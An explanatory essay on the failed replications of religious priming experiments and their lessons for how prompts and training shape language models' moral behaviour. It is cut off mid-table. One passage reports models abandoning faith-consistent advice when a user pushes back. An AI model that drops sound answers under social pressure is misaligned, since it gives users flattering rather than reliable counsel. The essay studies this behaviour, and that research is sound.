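# What the religious priming replication debate teaches about context effects on the moral behaviour of language models

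## What is religious priming, and why is it being compared with prompting a language model?

In religious priming experiments, psychologists expose people to religious words, images, sounds or texts, then check whether their later judgements or actions differ from those of people exposed to something neutral. Researchers are mostly interested in prosocial behaviour, meaning acts that benefit others but leave oneself worse off in some way, such as giving money away or declining to cheat. In 2007, Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan reported in *God Is Watching You* that a few religious words made people more generous to strangers. Psychologists have argued about such findings ever since. *Past its prime?*, a review of the method, found no consensus on whether the effects replicate, meaning whether they reappear when other researchers look for them.

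The argument now matters outside psychology. In *Build an Angel, Not a Demigod*, a 2026 commentary for the Washington Post, Bill Drexel proposed that companies building artificial intelligence should take religion seriously as a way of making their systems behave. Drexel, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, starts from the alignment problem, the fear that AI systems will outgrow human control while pursuing goals that differ from ours. The labs favour secular ethics as a restraint, but Drexel thinks it is weaker than religion. He writes that religious commitment does better than secular interventions at increasing charitable giving and volunteering, and at reducing criminal recidivism and drug addiction. Professional ethicists behave no better than their colleagues in other departments, and in one study they paid their conference fees at a slightly lower rate. Learning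 to reason about morality does not seem to make people behave morally, whereas Drexel argues that conviction does.

To apply the point to machines, Drexel cites Tim Hwang, who runs the Institute for a Christian Machine Intelligence and has published working papers in which scripture raised a model's moral reasoning scores. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI advice upholds the user's own religion, reports that these gains appeared in larger models but not in smaller ones. Hwang also estimates that the leading models have already absorbed Christian writing equal to about 15 English-language Wikipedias. Drexel complains that most labs treat all this as background noise when they could build on it. A model with something like the doctrine of original sin might distrust its own benign-looking motives, and the Hindu idea of dharma, or rightful duty, might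 restrain one inclined to gather power.

Some AI companies are already asking for religious advice. ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026) reported that Anthropic had met scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and that Meta, Google and Amazon had sent representatives to the Vatican. In the same report, Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, doubts that anyone can separate a religion's moral principles from its rituals, relationships and the rest of religious life. He thinks the attempt favours religions of scripture and distorts the others.

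Keane's worry points to a gap in Drexel's argument. Religious commitment takes years of belief, practice and company, but Hwang's models only received some scripture before being tested. The nearest human equivalent is a prime, and Drexel's article does not mention the priming experiments. Unlike most of the evidence on religious people, these experiments can also separate cause from correlation. Shariff and Norenzayan noted that if believers give more, generosity may have drawn them to religion, or a tendency to feel guilty may have made them both religious and generous. Researchers can rule out these explanations by choosing at random who sees the religious words.

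### How psychologists prime people and measure the result

An implicit prime is a cue that experimenters hope participants won't connect with the later task. Shariff and Norenzayan used a word puzzle in which participants received ten jumbled sentences of five words each, and had to drop one word from each and put the others in order, so that "felt she eradicate spirit the" became "she felt the spirit". Half of the sentences contained a religious word (spirit, divine, God, sacred or prophet). With an explicit prime, experimenters openly ask people to think about, read about or listen to religious material, for example by having them read a psalm before the task.

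Psychologists hide primes because of demand characteristics, which are cues from which participants can infer what the experimenter expects and which lead them to do it. Someone who reads the parable of the Good Samaritan at a psychologist's request, then receives money and a chance to share it, can probably guess that the psychologist wants them to share.

The task that follows is often a dictator game, in which one player alone decides how much of a sum to give to an anonymous second player. In the 2007 version, the first player found ten one-dollar coins and could keep any number of them, leaving the rest for the second player. A player who cared only about money would keep all ten.

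To compare results across studies, researchers convert them into a standardised effect size, written d or g. This is the difference between the two group means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their group's mean:

d = (mean of primed group − mean of control group) / standard deviation

In the first of the 2007 experiments, the primed group left $4.22 on average and the control group left $1.84. The reported effect size (d) is 1.07, so the $2.38 difference implies a standard deviation of about $2.20. By the usual rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so this was a very large effect for unscrambling ten sentences.

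Statistical power is the probability that a study yields a significant result if the effect has a stated true size. A result is conventionally called significant when a difference at least that large would occur less than one time in twenty if the prime did nothing. In a study with 25 people in each group, power is about 95 per cent if the true d is 1.07, about 40 per cent if it is 0.5, and about 10 per cent if it is 0.2. With groups of that size, an observed d has to exceed about 0.57 to be significant, so any significant effect will appear at least that large, even if the true effect is much smaller.

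Preregistration means researchers fix their hypotheses, sample and analysis in a dated public record before they see the data. A team that has registered the average number of coins left by all participants as its outcome cannot quietly switch to the share of believers who left exactly half just because that comparison gave a more favourable result.

### What a language model carries from one moment to the next

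A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the numbers that training has fixed, and on its context, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. The context includes the user's question, the earlier turns of the conversation and any system prompt, the standing text that a developer places ahead of everything else. In symbols, the model computes

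P(answer | context; W)

where W stands for the weights. A prompt changes the context. It leaves W exactly as it was. When the user opens a new conversation the context starts afresh, and the model begins from the same W as before.

Some chatbots seem to remember their users, usually because software around the model stores notes or old conversations and adds some of them to the context of the next conversation. Saved memory is therefore only more context, and a researcher can remove it by not supplying it. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026), by Brett Israelsen and colleagues, compared models' responses about converting from one religion to another with their responses about converting in the opposite direction. The researchers left out user profiles, chat history and guidance in system prompts, so that any asymmetry came from the trained models and the question as asked.

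Unlike prompting, training changes a model's weights, and researchers can split that change into parts. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models that acquired six beliefs through training, with a weight update for each. The researchers split each update into a part common to all six beliefs, a part that separated the negative beliefs from the positive ones, and a part specific to that belief. They could then remove a part from the update.

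The comparison with human subjects is imperfect because a prime persists differently in a person and a model. A person who has unscrambled a sentence about God no longer has it in front of them during the dictator game, so any remaining effect depends on a change in the person. A model that reads a psalm before answering has the full text in its context while it produces every token of the answer, but retains nothing of the psalm after the conversation ends. A prime might therefore affect a model more reliably than a person during the conversation, but have less effect afterwards.

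### Primes, instructions and personas

Many kinds of text can go into a context, and they do not all count as primes. A contextual prime is text that does not instruct the model how to act in the task that the researcher scores. Suppose the task is a dictator game with ten coins, and the researcher puts one of these lines before the question:

- a contextual prime: "Today's reading is Psalm 23: The Lord is my shepherd; I shall not want."
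- an instruction: "Whenever you divide money, leave the other player at least half."
- a persona: "You are Brother Anselm, a monk who gave away everything he owned."

Suppose also that the model leaves two coins when it sees none of these lines, and five when it sees any one of them. The same increase would mean something different in each case. After the instruction, it would show that the model does what users ask. After the persona, it would show that the model can predict what a monk would do, which doesn't require the model to be more generous itself. The psalm neither tells the model to give nor assigns it a role, so the increase is harder to explain. Perhaps devotional language and generous acts occur together in its training text. Or perhaps the model has inferred what answer a person who pastes in a psalm would like to see, which would be the machine counterpart of demand characteristics.

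The religious content of scripture may also have little to do with any shift in a model's moral judgements after reading it. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports several cases in which morally irrelevant context led models to behave immorally. If irrelevant text can shift a model's judgements, a shift after scripture is weak evidence of a religious effect until someone has tested non-religious text of similar length and style.

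The boundary between a prime and an instruction is not sharp. "Thou shalt not steal" is scripture, but before a task about theft it is also an instruction. Kadous and colleagues tested two texts that differ in how much they instruct. One was a single sentence telling the model that it was talking with, for example, a practising Catholic or Muslim who wanted to live by that faith. This sentence comes close to specifying whose standard the advice should meet, but it does not dictate any advice. The other was a full guide to counselling a believer in that tradition, and such a guide is mostly instruction.

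### Four tests of durability

A durable change is one that outlasts the prime, so whether a change counts as durable depends on what "outlasts" means. There are at least four ways to test this, some harder than others.

The distance test puts unrelated text between the prime and the task, such as twenty pages of tax guidance between a psalm and the coin task. A prompt alone can pass this test because the psalm is still in the context when the model reaches the task. However, Kadous and colleagues describe a companion experiment in which religious guidance in the prompt lost effect as filler, up to 12,000 tokens, separated it from the user's dilemma. Researchers who claim that an effect survives distance should therefore report how much text separated the prime from the task.

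In the pushback test, the user argues with the model's first answer. Kadous and colleagues ran one such conversation about a Catholic whose dying father might choose medical assistance in dying. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which had the one-sentence description of the user, first gave advice that fitted Catholic teaching, and the judge (another language model) gave it the top score, +1. The user then asked Terra to set the faith aside for a moment. Terra did so, and the judge scored the whole conversation −1, the lowest possible. Terra still had the description at that point, because the experimenters had repeated it at the start of each message.

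With that one sentence, models partly backed away from about one in six of their initially correct answers across all conversations. With the full guide, the average loss under pressure was close to zero for three of the five models. So a prompt alone can pass the pushback test too, but the text that did best here was a page of guidance, which is much more than a prime. The scores were also for advice to somebody else, and may not carry over to how a model divides coins of its own.

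The new-conversation test is stricter. The researcher primes a model in one conversation, opens another without the prime, and gives the task there. No prompt can pass this test by itself. We know this without an experiment because the weights are unchanged and the new context contains nothing from the first conversation, so P(answer | context; W) is the same as if the priming had never happened. Answers may still differ between runs, but only because models usually pick at random among the likelier tokens. If a memory feature brings the psalm, or a note the model wrote after reading it, into the second conversation, the researcher has not run the test. An effect can pass only if the weights change, for instance by training the model to answer without a text as it used to answer with it.

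The last test, retraining, applies to a change already in the weights. The researcher trains the altered model further on something else and checks whether the change remains. For example, a model that has learned to leave half its coins in a dictator game might be trained on computer code and then play another game. Developers train models in stages, so a disposition that the next stage erases may never reach a user. A prompt alone cannot pass this test either, because it doesn't change the weights and so leaves nothing for later training to preserve. A researcher could show the model the same psalm before and after the extra training and find that it raises the gift both times, but this would only show that the model still responds to psalms, as it did before anyone primed it.

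## What did the first experiments find, and how was the effect explained?

The first studies of religious priming tested whether the effect existed, not how long it lasted. Shariff and Norenzayan moved each participant straight from the word puzzle to the ten coins, so the effect only had to last until the next task.

### God, the police and ten coins

For the first experiment, Shariff and Norenzayan recruited 50 people through posters at the University of British Columbia (34 women and 16 men, average age 21) and gave half of them, chosen at random, the religious puzzle. Each participant sat alone behind a closed door. The other player was a confederate, who worked with the experimenters and only pretended to take part. The researchers told participants that this player would learn how many coins the giver left, but not who the giver was. They kept the giver anonymous because people tend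 to give more when it could affect their reputation, and they wanted to measure generosity without that influence.

People who had unscrambled religious words left $4.22 on average, compared with $1.84 in the control group, largely because the most common choice changed. Of the 25 people in the control group, nine left nothing and three left exactly $5. Of the 25 in the religious group, four left nothing and 13 left exactly $5. The words seem to have moved some people from keeping everything to splitting the money evenly. Shariff and Norenzayan tested this shift separately, but only among people who had left either nothing or exactly $5, which excluded 21 of the 50. That choice deserves some suspicion because the study was not preregistered, but the difference in averages does not depend on it.

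The two psychologists acknowledged that, because the control group in the first experiment had no priming task, any word puzzle might have made people more generous. In the second experiment, the control group therefore unscrambled sentences with no religious content. The researchers also recruited more widely, using posters and newspaper advertisements around Vancouver. Of the 78 participants, aged 17 to 82, only about a fifth were students. The researchers excluded three who had guessed something close to the hypothesis, which left three groups of 25.

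The third group unscrambled sentences containing the words civic, jury, court, police and contract. Shariff and Norenzayan used this group to test an old idea, which they traced to Voltaire and Rousseau, that secular institutions can supply whatever moral benefits religion brings. The control group left $2.56 on average and the religious group left $4.56 (d = 0.71). The third group left $4.44 (d = 0.67), 12 cents less than the religious group.

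Drexel's case for religious AI rests on the claim that religion restrains people better than secular morality does, and the best-known priming experiment does not support that claim. With 25 people per group, the experiment was too small to detect a modest advantage for either kind of word, so it does not show that the two are equally effective. But a reader who accepts the religious result has no good reason to reject the secular one, which came from the same experiment and was almost as large.

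The participants' own religiosity seemed to matter much less than the puzzle. Among people who had seen no religious words, belief in God barely predicted giving, with correlations of 0.23 in the first experiment and −0.12 in the second, neither of them significant. This is only weak evidence that belief didn't matter, because in a group of 25 a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant. In the first experiment the religious words raised atheists' gifts by $2.95, more than the $1.88 rise among believers, but in the second they had no significant effect on atheists. Shariff and Norenzayan suspected that the results differed because they had changed their definition of an atheist. In the first experiment they counted people as atheists if they named no religion and scored low on belief in God, but in the second people also had to call themselves atheist or agnostic. That is possible,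 but the first experiment included only 19 atheists, and results from groups that small vary a lot by chance.

### Two early studies of cheating

The same year, Brandon Randolph-Seng and Michael Nielsen reported in *Honesty* (2007) that religious words made people cheat less. The abstract gives no cheating rates. Randolph-Seng's thesis, *The Automatic Consequences of Religious Priming* (2007), describes two pilot studies with the same designs and pattern of results.

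Both used the circle task, which dates from the 1920s. The participant, alone and unobserved in a room, has to write numbers inside small circles with their eyes closed. The experimenter gives an unrealistic idea of what a good score is and offers extra course credit for doing well, so there is a reason to peek. An earlier study measured how students scored when they could not cheat, and the researcher counts anyone who scores more than three standard deviations above that average as a cheat. An honest person would score that high about one time in a thousand.

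In the first pilot study, participants unscrambled sentences containing religious, sporting or neutral words. By the circle-task criterion, 44 per cent of the neutral-word group and 50 per cent of the sports-word group cheated, but nobody in the religious-word group did. In the second, the words appeared on a screen for 80 milliseconds, away from where participants had to fix their eyes, and a row of Xs then covered the words. Participants thought they were judging whether a flash had come from the left or the right. In the control group, 20 per cent cheated, and nobody in the religious-word group did. Participants' own religiosity made no difference.

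The samples were tiny, with 45 and 47 people according to the thesis. About 10 per cent of participants in the second study cheated, which is roughly five people, and all of them were in the control group. If the religious words had no effect, all five would still have been in the control group about 3 per cent of the time. They would all have been in the same group, whichever it was, about 5 per cent of the time, which is right at the conventional limit for significance.

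For the main study in the thesis, Randolph-Seng tested 122 students and kept 100 for analysis. After flashes of general religious words, such as faith, worship and salvation, 21 per cent cheated. He had changed the procedure by asking participants to write their scores on a sheet that already listed high scores, supposedly from earlier participants, and he thought this might have weakened the prime. He also pointed out that a larger sample makes it more likely that somebody will cheat. This second point weakens the pilot studies more than he acknowledged, because with only about two dozen people in a group, a true cheating rate of 10 per cent would produce no cheaters about one time in twelve.

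The best-known honesty study used an explicit prime. In *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (2008), Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely asked students to write down either as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember or ten books they had read at school. The students then had four minutes to search grids of numbers for pairs that added up to ten, with a chance of winning money for every grid they solved. Some handed in their work for checking, while others kept it and reported only a score, so they could lie.

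Students whose work was checked solved about 3.1 grids on average, whichever list they had written. Among those who could lie, the students who had listed books claimed 4.2, about one more than the checked students solved, while those who had listed commandments claimed only 2.8 (d = 0.48). Mazar, Amir and Ariely proposed that people cheat only as far as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest, and that a reminder of moral standards lowers that limit. On this account the reminder need not be religious, so a secular honour code should work too.

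This result has since lost most of its value as evidence. In 19 new runs of the experiment, with 4,674 participants in total, the commandments did not reduce cheating (Verschuere, 2018). How the original was carried out is also in doubt. According to Big Think, Ariely said that Aimee Drolet Rossi, a professor at UCLA, had run it for him, but in emails posted online, someone using an account in Rossi's name wrote that she had no memory of doing so.

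### Three explanations

Suppose the early results were real. Why would a handful of words change what people do with money?

One possibility is that ideas trigger the acts associated with them, which psychologists call ideomotor action. People associate God and prophets with charity, so reading those words would make them a little more willing to give. Shariff and Norenzayan compared this with earlier reports that people interrupt more after reading words about rudeness. This account doesn't require the giver to believe in God or feel observed. An atheist raised among Christians knows that prophets are supposed to approve of charity, so religious words should affect atheists and believers about equally.

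Randolph-Seng tested a version of this idea in his thesis. He thought that religious words bring to mind a stereotype of religious people, which participants then imitate. Earlier researchers had found that students walked more slowly after a prime about old people in general, but faster after one about the Dutch Queen Mother, apparently because they contrasted themselves with her. By analogy, he expected the names of religious figures, such as Noah, Moses and Christ, to lead to more cheating than general religious words. In his main study, 34 per cent of people cheated after the names and 21 per cent after the general words. The difference in cheating rates was not significant, although a one-sided comparison of average scores was. The study had no neutral group, so it could not show whether the names increased cheating, the general words reduced it, or neither had any effect.

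The second possibility, which gave the 2007 paper its title, is that religious words make people feel that a supernatural agent is watching, and people who feel watched behave better. Shariff and Norenzayan cited experiments in which stylised eyes on a computer screen increased gifts in the dictator game, and a picture of eyes increased payments into an honesty box for drinks. In another, students cheated less after someone casually mentioned that the ghost of a graduate student had been seen in the room. If this is right, the words should affect people who believe in a watchful God much more than convinced atheists. They should also make readers feel more exposed to judgement, which the 2007 experiments did not measure.

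Neither experiment shows which explanation is right. Atheists responded in the first, as the ideomotor account predicts, but not in the second, as the watcher account predicts, though the difference between atheists and believers in the second was not significant (p = 0.14). The secular words don't distinguish the two accounts either, because "police" and "court" suggest both fairness and surveillance. A better test would compare words that suggest kindness but no observer, such as "charity", with words that suggest an observer indifferent to morals. Shariff and Norenzayan allowed that both mechanisms might operate together. In a follow-up, they found no sign that religious words changed people's mood or made them more empathetic. Randolph-Seng and Nielsen (2008), in *Is God Really Watching You?*, replied that unclear theory and the choice of methods left both interpretations in doubt.

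The third explanation, demand characteristics, is the least flattering to the research. It predicts larger effects when the prime is obvious, when the experimenter expects the effect, and when the virtuous answer is obvious, as it is in the dictator game. A researcher quoted by PsyPost similarly complained that participants in studies claiming religious or moral ideas help people delay gratification could easily guess which response would make them look good. He and his colleagues had 69 people unscramble sentences and then take part in an auction, where it is harder to see which bid would look virtuous. The religious sentences did not make them more patient.

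Shariff and Norenzayan thought they had ruled out the possibility that participants had guessed the study's purpose and behaved accordingly. At the end of the second experiment, they asked participants in writing what they thought the study was about and whether anything had seemed odd, and then interviewed them. Only three people mentioned a link between religion and generosity, and none of them had received the religious prime. Five others mentioned religion vaguely, perhaps because they had just answered questions about their own beliefs. The three were excluded from the analysis, but including them or removing the five made no difference to the results.

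This is reasonable evidence against a conscious plan to please the experimenter. It is much weaker evidence that people hadn't noticed the words, since participants may not volunteer a suspicion, or may not realise they had one until asked directly. The flashed words in the second cheating study were meant to remove this problem, but may not have removed it completely. When Randolph-Seng used the same flashes in his main study, he excluded 13 of the 122 participants because they had some awareness of the prime.

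### When the experimenter knows what should happen

The clearest evidence on expectations comes from a priming study unrelated to religion. In 1996 John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows reported that students walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences containing words about old age. This finding helped make the ideomotor account seem plausible. Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the experiment in Brussels with 120 students. They replaced the original stopwatch with hidden infrared sensors and put the puzzles in envelopes so that the experimenters did not know which version each student received. The primed students took 6.27 seconds to walk the distance and the others took 6.39, a difference that chance could easily explain.

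They also found that the students had noticed more than they reported. When questioned, only four of the primed students said that the sentences had to do with old people. But when they had to choose among pictures of four kinds of people, the primed group picked the elderly person more often than chance. The probe in the 2007 dictator game study had no such forced choice, so it could have missed the same partial awareness.

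In a second experiment, Doyen and colleagues told five experimenters that primed participants would walk slowly and five that they would walk fast. To make the claim convincing, they used a confederate who behaved as predicted as each experimenter's first participant. The experimenters knew who had received the prime. When they expected slowness, the primed participants did walk more slowly, taking 6.95 seconds against 6.52 for the others. When they expected speed, the sensors recorded no effect of the prime (6.07 seconds against 6.01). The experimenters also used stopwatches, and those who expected speed mistakenly timed the primed participants as faster.

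So the prime worked only when the experimenter expected it to, presumably because experimenters gave unintended cues. Expectation alone was not enough either, since primed participants walked no faster than the rest when the experimenter expected them to. Doyen and colleagues concluded that the effect requires both the prime and a matching expectation. That conclusion needs some caution, because the second experiment had only 50 participants across four conditions, the same weakness as in the studies it questions. The first experiment provides firmer evidence. For the dictator game, Shariff and Norenzayan do not report whether their experimenters knew who had unscrambled which sentences. Counting coins leaves less room for error than using a stopwatch, but an experimenter who knew could still have treated the groups differently before they reached the coins.

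### Why small studies overstate their effects

There is reason to think the early estimates of the effect were too large, even if demand and unconscious cueing played no part. Later calculations put the statistical power of the two dictator game experiments at 0.54 and 0.52, which is the power a study with 25 people per group has if the true d is just under 0.6.

Suppose that religious words really do raise gifts by 0.6 standard deviations, or $1.32 if the standard deviation is $2.20, and that 100 teams run the first experiment. Their results will differ because each team happens to recruit a different mix of generous and mean people. A difference has to exceed about $1.25 to be significant. About 54 teams will find a significant increase, averaging about $1.77, and the other 46 will find an average increase of about $0.78. The average across all 100 teams will be close to the true increase,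 but if only the 54 publish, readers will think the effect is a third larger than it is.

The same calculation works for any true effect. Let s be the standard error, which measures how much estimates of d vary from one study to the next (about 0.28 here), and let c be the smallest significant d (about 0.57). If the estimates follow a normal curve, the average significant estimate in the expected direction is

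true d + s × φ(z) / power, where z = (c − true d) / s

and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. For a true d of 0.6, this gives 0.6 + 0.28 × 0.40 / 0.54, or about 0.81. The second term is always positive, so significant results overstate the true effect on average whatever its size. The overstatement grows as power falls.

| True d | Power with 25 per group | Average significant d | Overstatement |
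|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.70 | 3.5 times |
| 0.4 | 28% | 0.74 | 1.9 times |
| 0.6 | 54% | 0.81 | 1.3 times |
| 1.0 | 94% | 1.04 | hardly any |

The third column barely changes in the first three rows. In studies this small, significant results look much the same whether the true effect is small or fairly large, so the second experiment's published d of 0.71 is weak evidence of which it is. A small true effect is less likely to produce the first experiment's 1.07, but it could. Either figure may still be accurate, because the overstatement is an average over many studies. The overstatement also arises only if significant results are more likely to be published or noticed, which was a safe assumption about psychology in 2007.

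This error can lead later studies to recruit too few people. A team that assumed the true effect size was 1.07 would conclude that 20 people per group gave them a 90 per cent chance of detecting it. If the true effect size were 0.4, their chance would be less than one in four, and they would need about 130 people per group to raise it to 90 per cent. At least two teams have since failed to reproduce the effect that Shariff and Norenzayan reported, and these failures are stronger evidence against it if more people took part.

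## What happened when other researchers repeated the experiments?

In 2015 Cristina Gomes and Michael McCullough repeated the dictator game experiment in a preregistered study of 650 people, about five times as many as Shariff and Norenzayan had tested in their two experiments combined. People who had unscrambled neutral sentences left an average of $4.49 out of $10, and people who had unscrambled religious ones left $4.28 (Billingsley, Gomes and McCullough, 2018, *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers*). The difference, a d of about −0.06, was slight and in the opposite direction to the original effect.

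Researchers usually report the uncertainty of an estimate as a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repetitions of a study, about 95 per cent of such ranges would contain the true effect. Even if only a third of the 650 people were in each of these two groups, the interval would run from about −0.25 to 0.13. For the 2007 experiment that also used neutral sentences, where d was 0.71, the interval runs from about 0.14 to 1.28, so the two do not overlap.

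Gomes and McCullough also averaged their result with those of the five earlier dictator game experiments they could find. The combined effect was 0.37, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.83. After a correction for publication bias, it was −0.12, with an interval from −0.45 to 0.21. Six experiments are too few to settle much, and both intervals include zero as well as effects large enough to matter. Two years later, Miyatake and Higuchi repeated the experiment with Japanese students and did not reproduce the original result either.

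### Were the participants already too generous?

The original authors replied in 2015 that Gomes and McCullough had not tested the idea fairly. As Billingsley and colleagues summarise the reply, religious words are supposed to make selfish people less selfish. The control group in the new study gave away 44.9 per cent of its money, compared with between 14 and 33 per cent for control groups in the earlier experiments. People who give nearly half have little selfishness left to reduce, and the theory doesn't predict that they will give more than half. The original authors suggested that the new participants may have come from a different population or felt less anonymous.

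This is a reasonable objection, but the published figures allow a partial check. Although the control group's average was near $5, the amounts people left varied enough for there to be room for improvement. The standard deviation was $3.49, which on a scale from $0 to $10 is possible only if at least three in ten people left less than half. Spread over the whole group, their shortfall from an even split comes to at least $1.50 per person. If the religious words had moved these people half-way to an even split and had no effect on anyone else, the average would have risen by at least 75 cents. It was 21 cents lower, and the upper end of the interval, on the same cautious assumption about group sizes, is an increase of about 46 cents.

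Perhaps the religious words move people towards an even split, so that generous people give less, selfish people give more, and the average stays the same. But gifts in the religious group would then have clustered more closely around $5, and they were slightly more spread out, with a standard deviation of $3.67. High generosity could explain why Gomes and McCullough found a smaller effect than the $2 increases of 2007, but it doesn't easily explain why they found none.

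Billingsley and colleagues then ran two preregistered experiments designed to meet the objection. They recruited 1,909 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do short tasks for small payments, and reused the scrambled sentences from 2007. The main differences were that participants played online, for $1 instead of $10, and that the researchers reworded the instructions slightly to avoid deceiving anyone. Participants could easily be selfish because no experimenter or other player was nearby.

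In the first experiment, participants who had unscrambled neutral sentences gave 28.4 per cent of their money, well inside the range that the original authors had called suitable. The religious words still made no detectable difference. After adjusting for the mix of religious and non-religious people, the average gift was 25.9 cents with religious words and 27.3 cents without.

The second experiment made it even easier to be selfish. Both players received 50 cents, and the participant provisionally received another 50, which they could keep or share. They could also take up to 50 cents from the other player. The average participant in the control groups took about 3 cents, so there was room for priming to make people more generous. Among people who did the word puzzle, those who had seen religious words took an average of 7.5 cents, compared with 4.8 cents for those who had seen neutral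 words.

Both experiments also included an explicit prime. Some participants wrote for five minutes about their beliefs and feelings about God and their religion or, if they weren't religious, about what the idea of God meant to them. The control group for this prime wrote about the things they had at home. The table gives each effect as a standardised effect size (g), with its 95 per cent interval.

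| Prime and participants | Experiment 1: giving only | Experiment 2: giving or taking |
|---|---|---|
| Word puzzle, everyone | −0.05 (−0.23 to 0.12) | −0.09 (−0.26 to 0.09) |
| Word puzzle, religious people | −0.07 (−0.29 to 0.15) | −0.15 (−0.36 to 0.07) |
| Essay, everyone | 0.19 (−0.07 to 0.45) | 0.02 (−0.23 to 0.27) |
| Essay, religious people | 0.20 (−0.12 to 0.53) | 0.21 (−0.11 to 0.52) |
| Essay, non-religious people | 0.18 (−0.27 to 0.62) | −0.17 (−0.59 to 0.24) |

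Billingsley and colleagues calculated Bayes factors to check whether the primes had no effect or the experiments were too small to detect one. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the same data. In the first experiment, the word-puzzle results were 6 to 16 times more likely if the religious words had no effect on giving than if they increased it. In the second, they were 9 to 20 times more likely.

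These ratios depend on how big an increase the second hypothesis allows. The researchers capped it at the gap between the control group's average and an even split. In the first experiment that gap was about 23 cents, or 0.8 standard deviations, so the ratios are mostly evidence against medium and large effects. The intervals are a better guide to small effects.

Together with the 2015 study, this makes three preregistered estimates for the word puzzle, all between −0.05 and −0.09. Billingsley and colleagues pooled them and reported an effect of −0.07, a slight reduction in generosity, with an interval from −0.12 to −0.01. That interval is too narrow, because they calculated the uncertainty from how much the three estimates differed, and these happened to be almost identical. An interval based on ordinary sampling error runs from about −0.17 to 0.04. So there is no good evidence that the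 words reduce generosity, and any increase is probably small.

The average effect across nine experiments, preregistered or not, was higher at 0.21, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.52. Smaller experiments tended to show larger effects, which is the pattern publication bias would produce.

The online setting doesn't seem to explain the failure to replicate, because Shariff and colleagues' own later meta-analysis included 25 experiments run online and found no difference between settings. Defenders of the original result also can't easily argue that ten scrambled sentences are too weak a prime, because they would then need another explanation for the 2007 result in Vancouver, where the same sentences supposedly raised gifts by $2 or more.

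The second experiment of 2007 had also suggested that the religious words affected giving and that belief in God did not. Billingsley and colleagues found roughly the reverse. Religious participants gave 8.6 cents more than the others in the first experiment (g = 0.30, interval 0.15 to 0.46) and 7 cents more in the second (g = 0.22, interval 0.07 to 0.37), whichever prime they had received. *Divine Prosociality* (Ruberto, 2024), a meta-analysis of 39 dictator game experiments, also found that believers gave more. These comparisons cannot show that religion caused the generosity, which is the problem that priming was supposed to solve. Billingsley and colleagues also point out that religious people may care more about not looking stingy.

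The researchers also tested one version of the watcher explanation. If people give more because they feel that God may punish them, the primes should work best on Christians who think of God as angry and punishing. Neither experiment showed this, but both had too few people to rule it out. One comparison in the first experiment did reach significance, but because Christians with an unusually mild view of God gave less after the religious word puzzle (19 cents) than after the neutral one (42 cents). The theory doesn't predict this, and the comparison included only 66 people in four groups, so the result looks like chance.

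### Does an open reminder work better?

Putting scripture in a language model's prompt is more like giving people the essays than the word puzzle, because the religious material isn't hidden. The essays also produced the only result that somewhat supports the priming hypothesis. Among religious people, the essay about God had nearly the same estimated effect in both experiments, 0.20 and 0.21.

Neither estimate was significant alone. Billingsley and colleagues combined them, reported an interval from 0.14 to 0.27, and concluded that the effect was small but reliable. This interval has the same fault as their other pooled interval, and the fault is worse here because there are only two estimates, which happened to agree to within 0.01. Ordinary pooling gives an interval from about −0.02 to 0.43. The effect may well be real, but these data do not establish it. The researchers calculated that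 a study would need 620 religious participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of this size. The essay conditions had 159 in the first experiment and 160 in the second.

The unequal group sizes raise another doubt. The first experiment ended with 88 usable essays about God and 152 about household objects, and the second with 103 and 148. Random assignment should have produced roughly equal groups. More people dropped out of the essay conditions than out of the word puzzles, and the researchers also removed people whose essays were too short or who suspected that the study was about religion and generosity. Writing about God is more likely to make people suspect this than writing about household objects. If the people who stayed and wrote at length about God were more devout or conscientious than those who left, they might have given more anyway.

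*Thinking about Karma and God reduces believers' selfishness in anonymous dictator games* (White, Kelly and colleagues, 2018) reported that thinking about God raised giving among believers but not non-believers. The same people made repeated decisions in these experiments, so demand characteristics remain a problem, as they do for the essays.

### Twenty-five laboratories and the Ten Commandments

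The Ten Commandments study also used an explicit prime, and its replication was much larger. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) coordinated 25 laboratories in 13 countries for *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*. All the laboratories followed one preregistered protocol that the original authors had checked. Nineteen met the conditions for the main analysis or had obtained an exception before anyone saw the data.

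As in the original, the students who could cheat tore out the sheet of number grids and kept it. Under the new protocol, the others tore out a blank page, so that neither the students nor the experimenters would notice that there were two versions. The instructions also described the Ten Commandments as "from the Bible", because in trials some people had not been sure what "Ten Commandments" meant.

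The placement of the grids may be a more important departure. They came in the middle of a 45-minute booklet, after several tasks for a separate replication. One of these had students unscramble sentences, many of them about hostile behaviour, so the students had been through one priming experiment before they reached the commandments. The original researchers had also placed the grids among other tasks but had kept no record of what those were. They agreed that the new tasks should not interfere.

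In 2008, students who could cheat claimed 1.45 fewer grids after listing commandments than after listing books. In the replication, they claimed 0.11 more (interval −0.09 to 0.31). The difference was 0.07 (−0.18 to 0.33) in the ten laboratories that had followed every rule and 0.17 (0.00 to 0.35) in all 25. The table lists the laboratories at the two extremes, the two American universities with the clearest religious affiliation, and Innsbruck, where students claimed by far the most grids.

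| Study or laboratory | Grids claimed after commandments | Grids claimed after books | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2008 | 2.77 | 4.22 | −1.45 (−2.61 to −0.29) |
| Grenoble, France | 2.19 | 2.56 | −0.37 (−1.18 to 0.44) |
| Abilene Christian, US | 3.19 | 3.28 | −0.09 (−1.06 to 0.87) |
| Brigham Young–Idaho, US | 2.34 | 2.15 | 0.19 (−0.51 to 0.90) |
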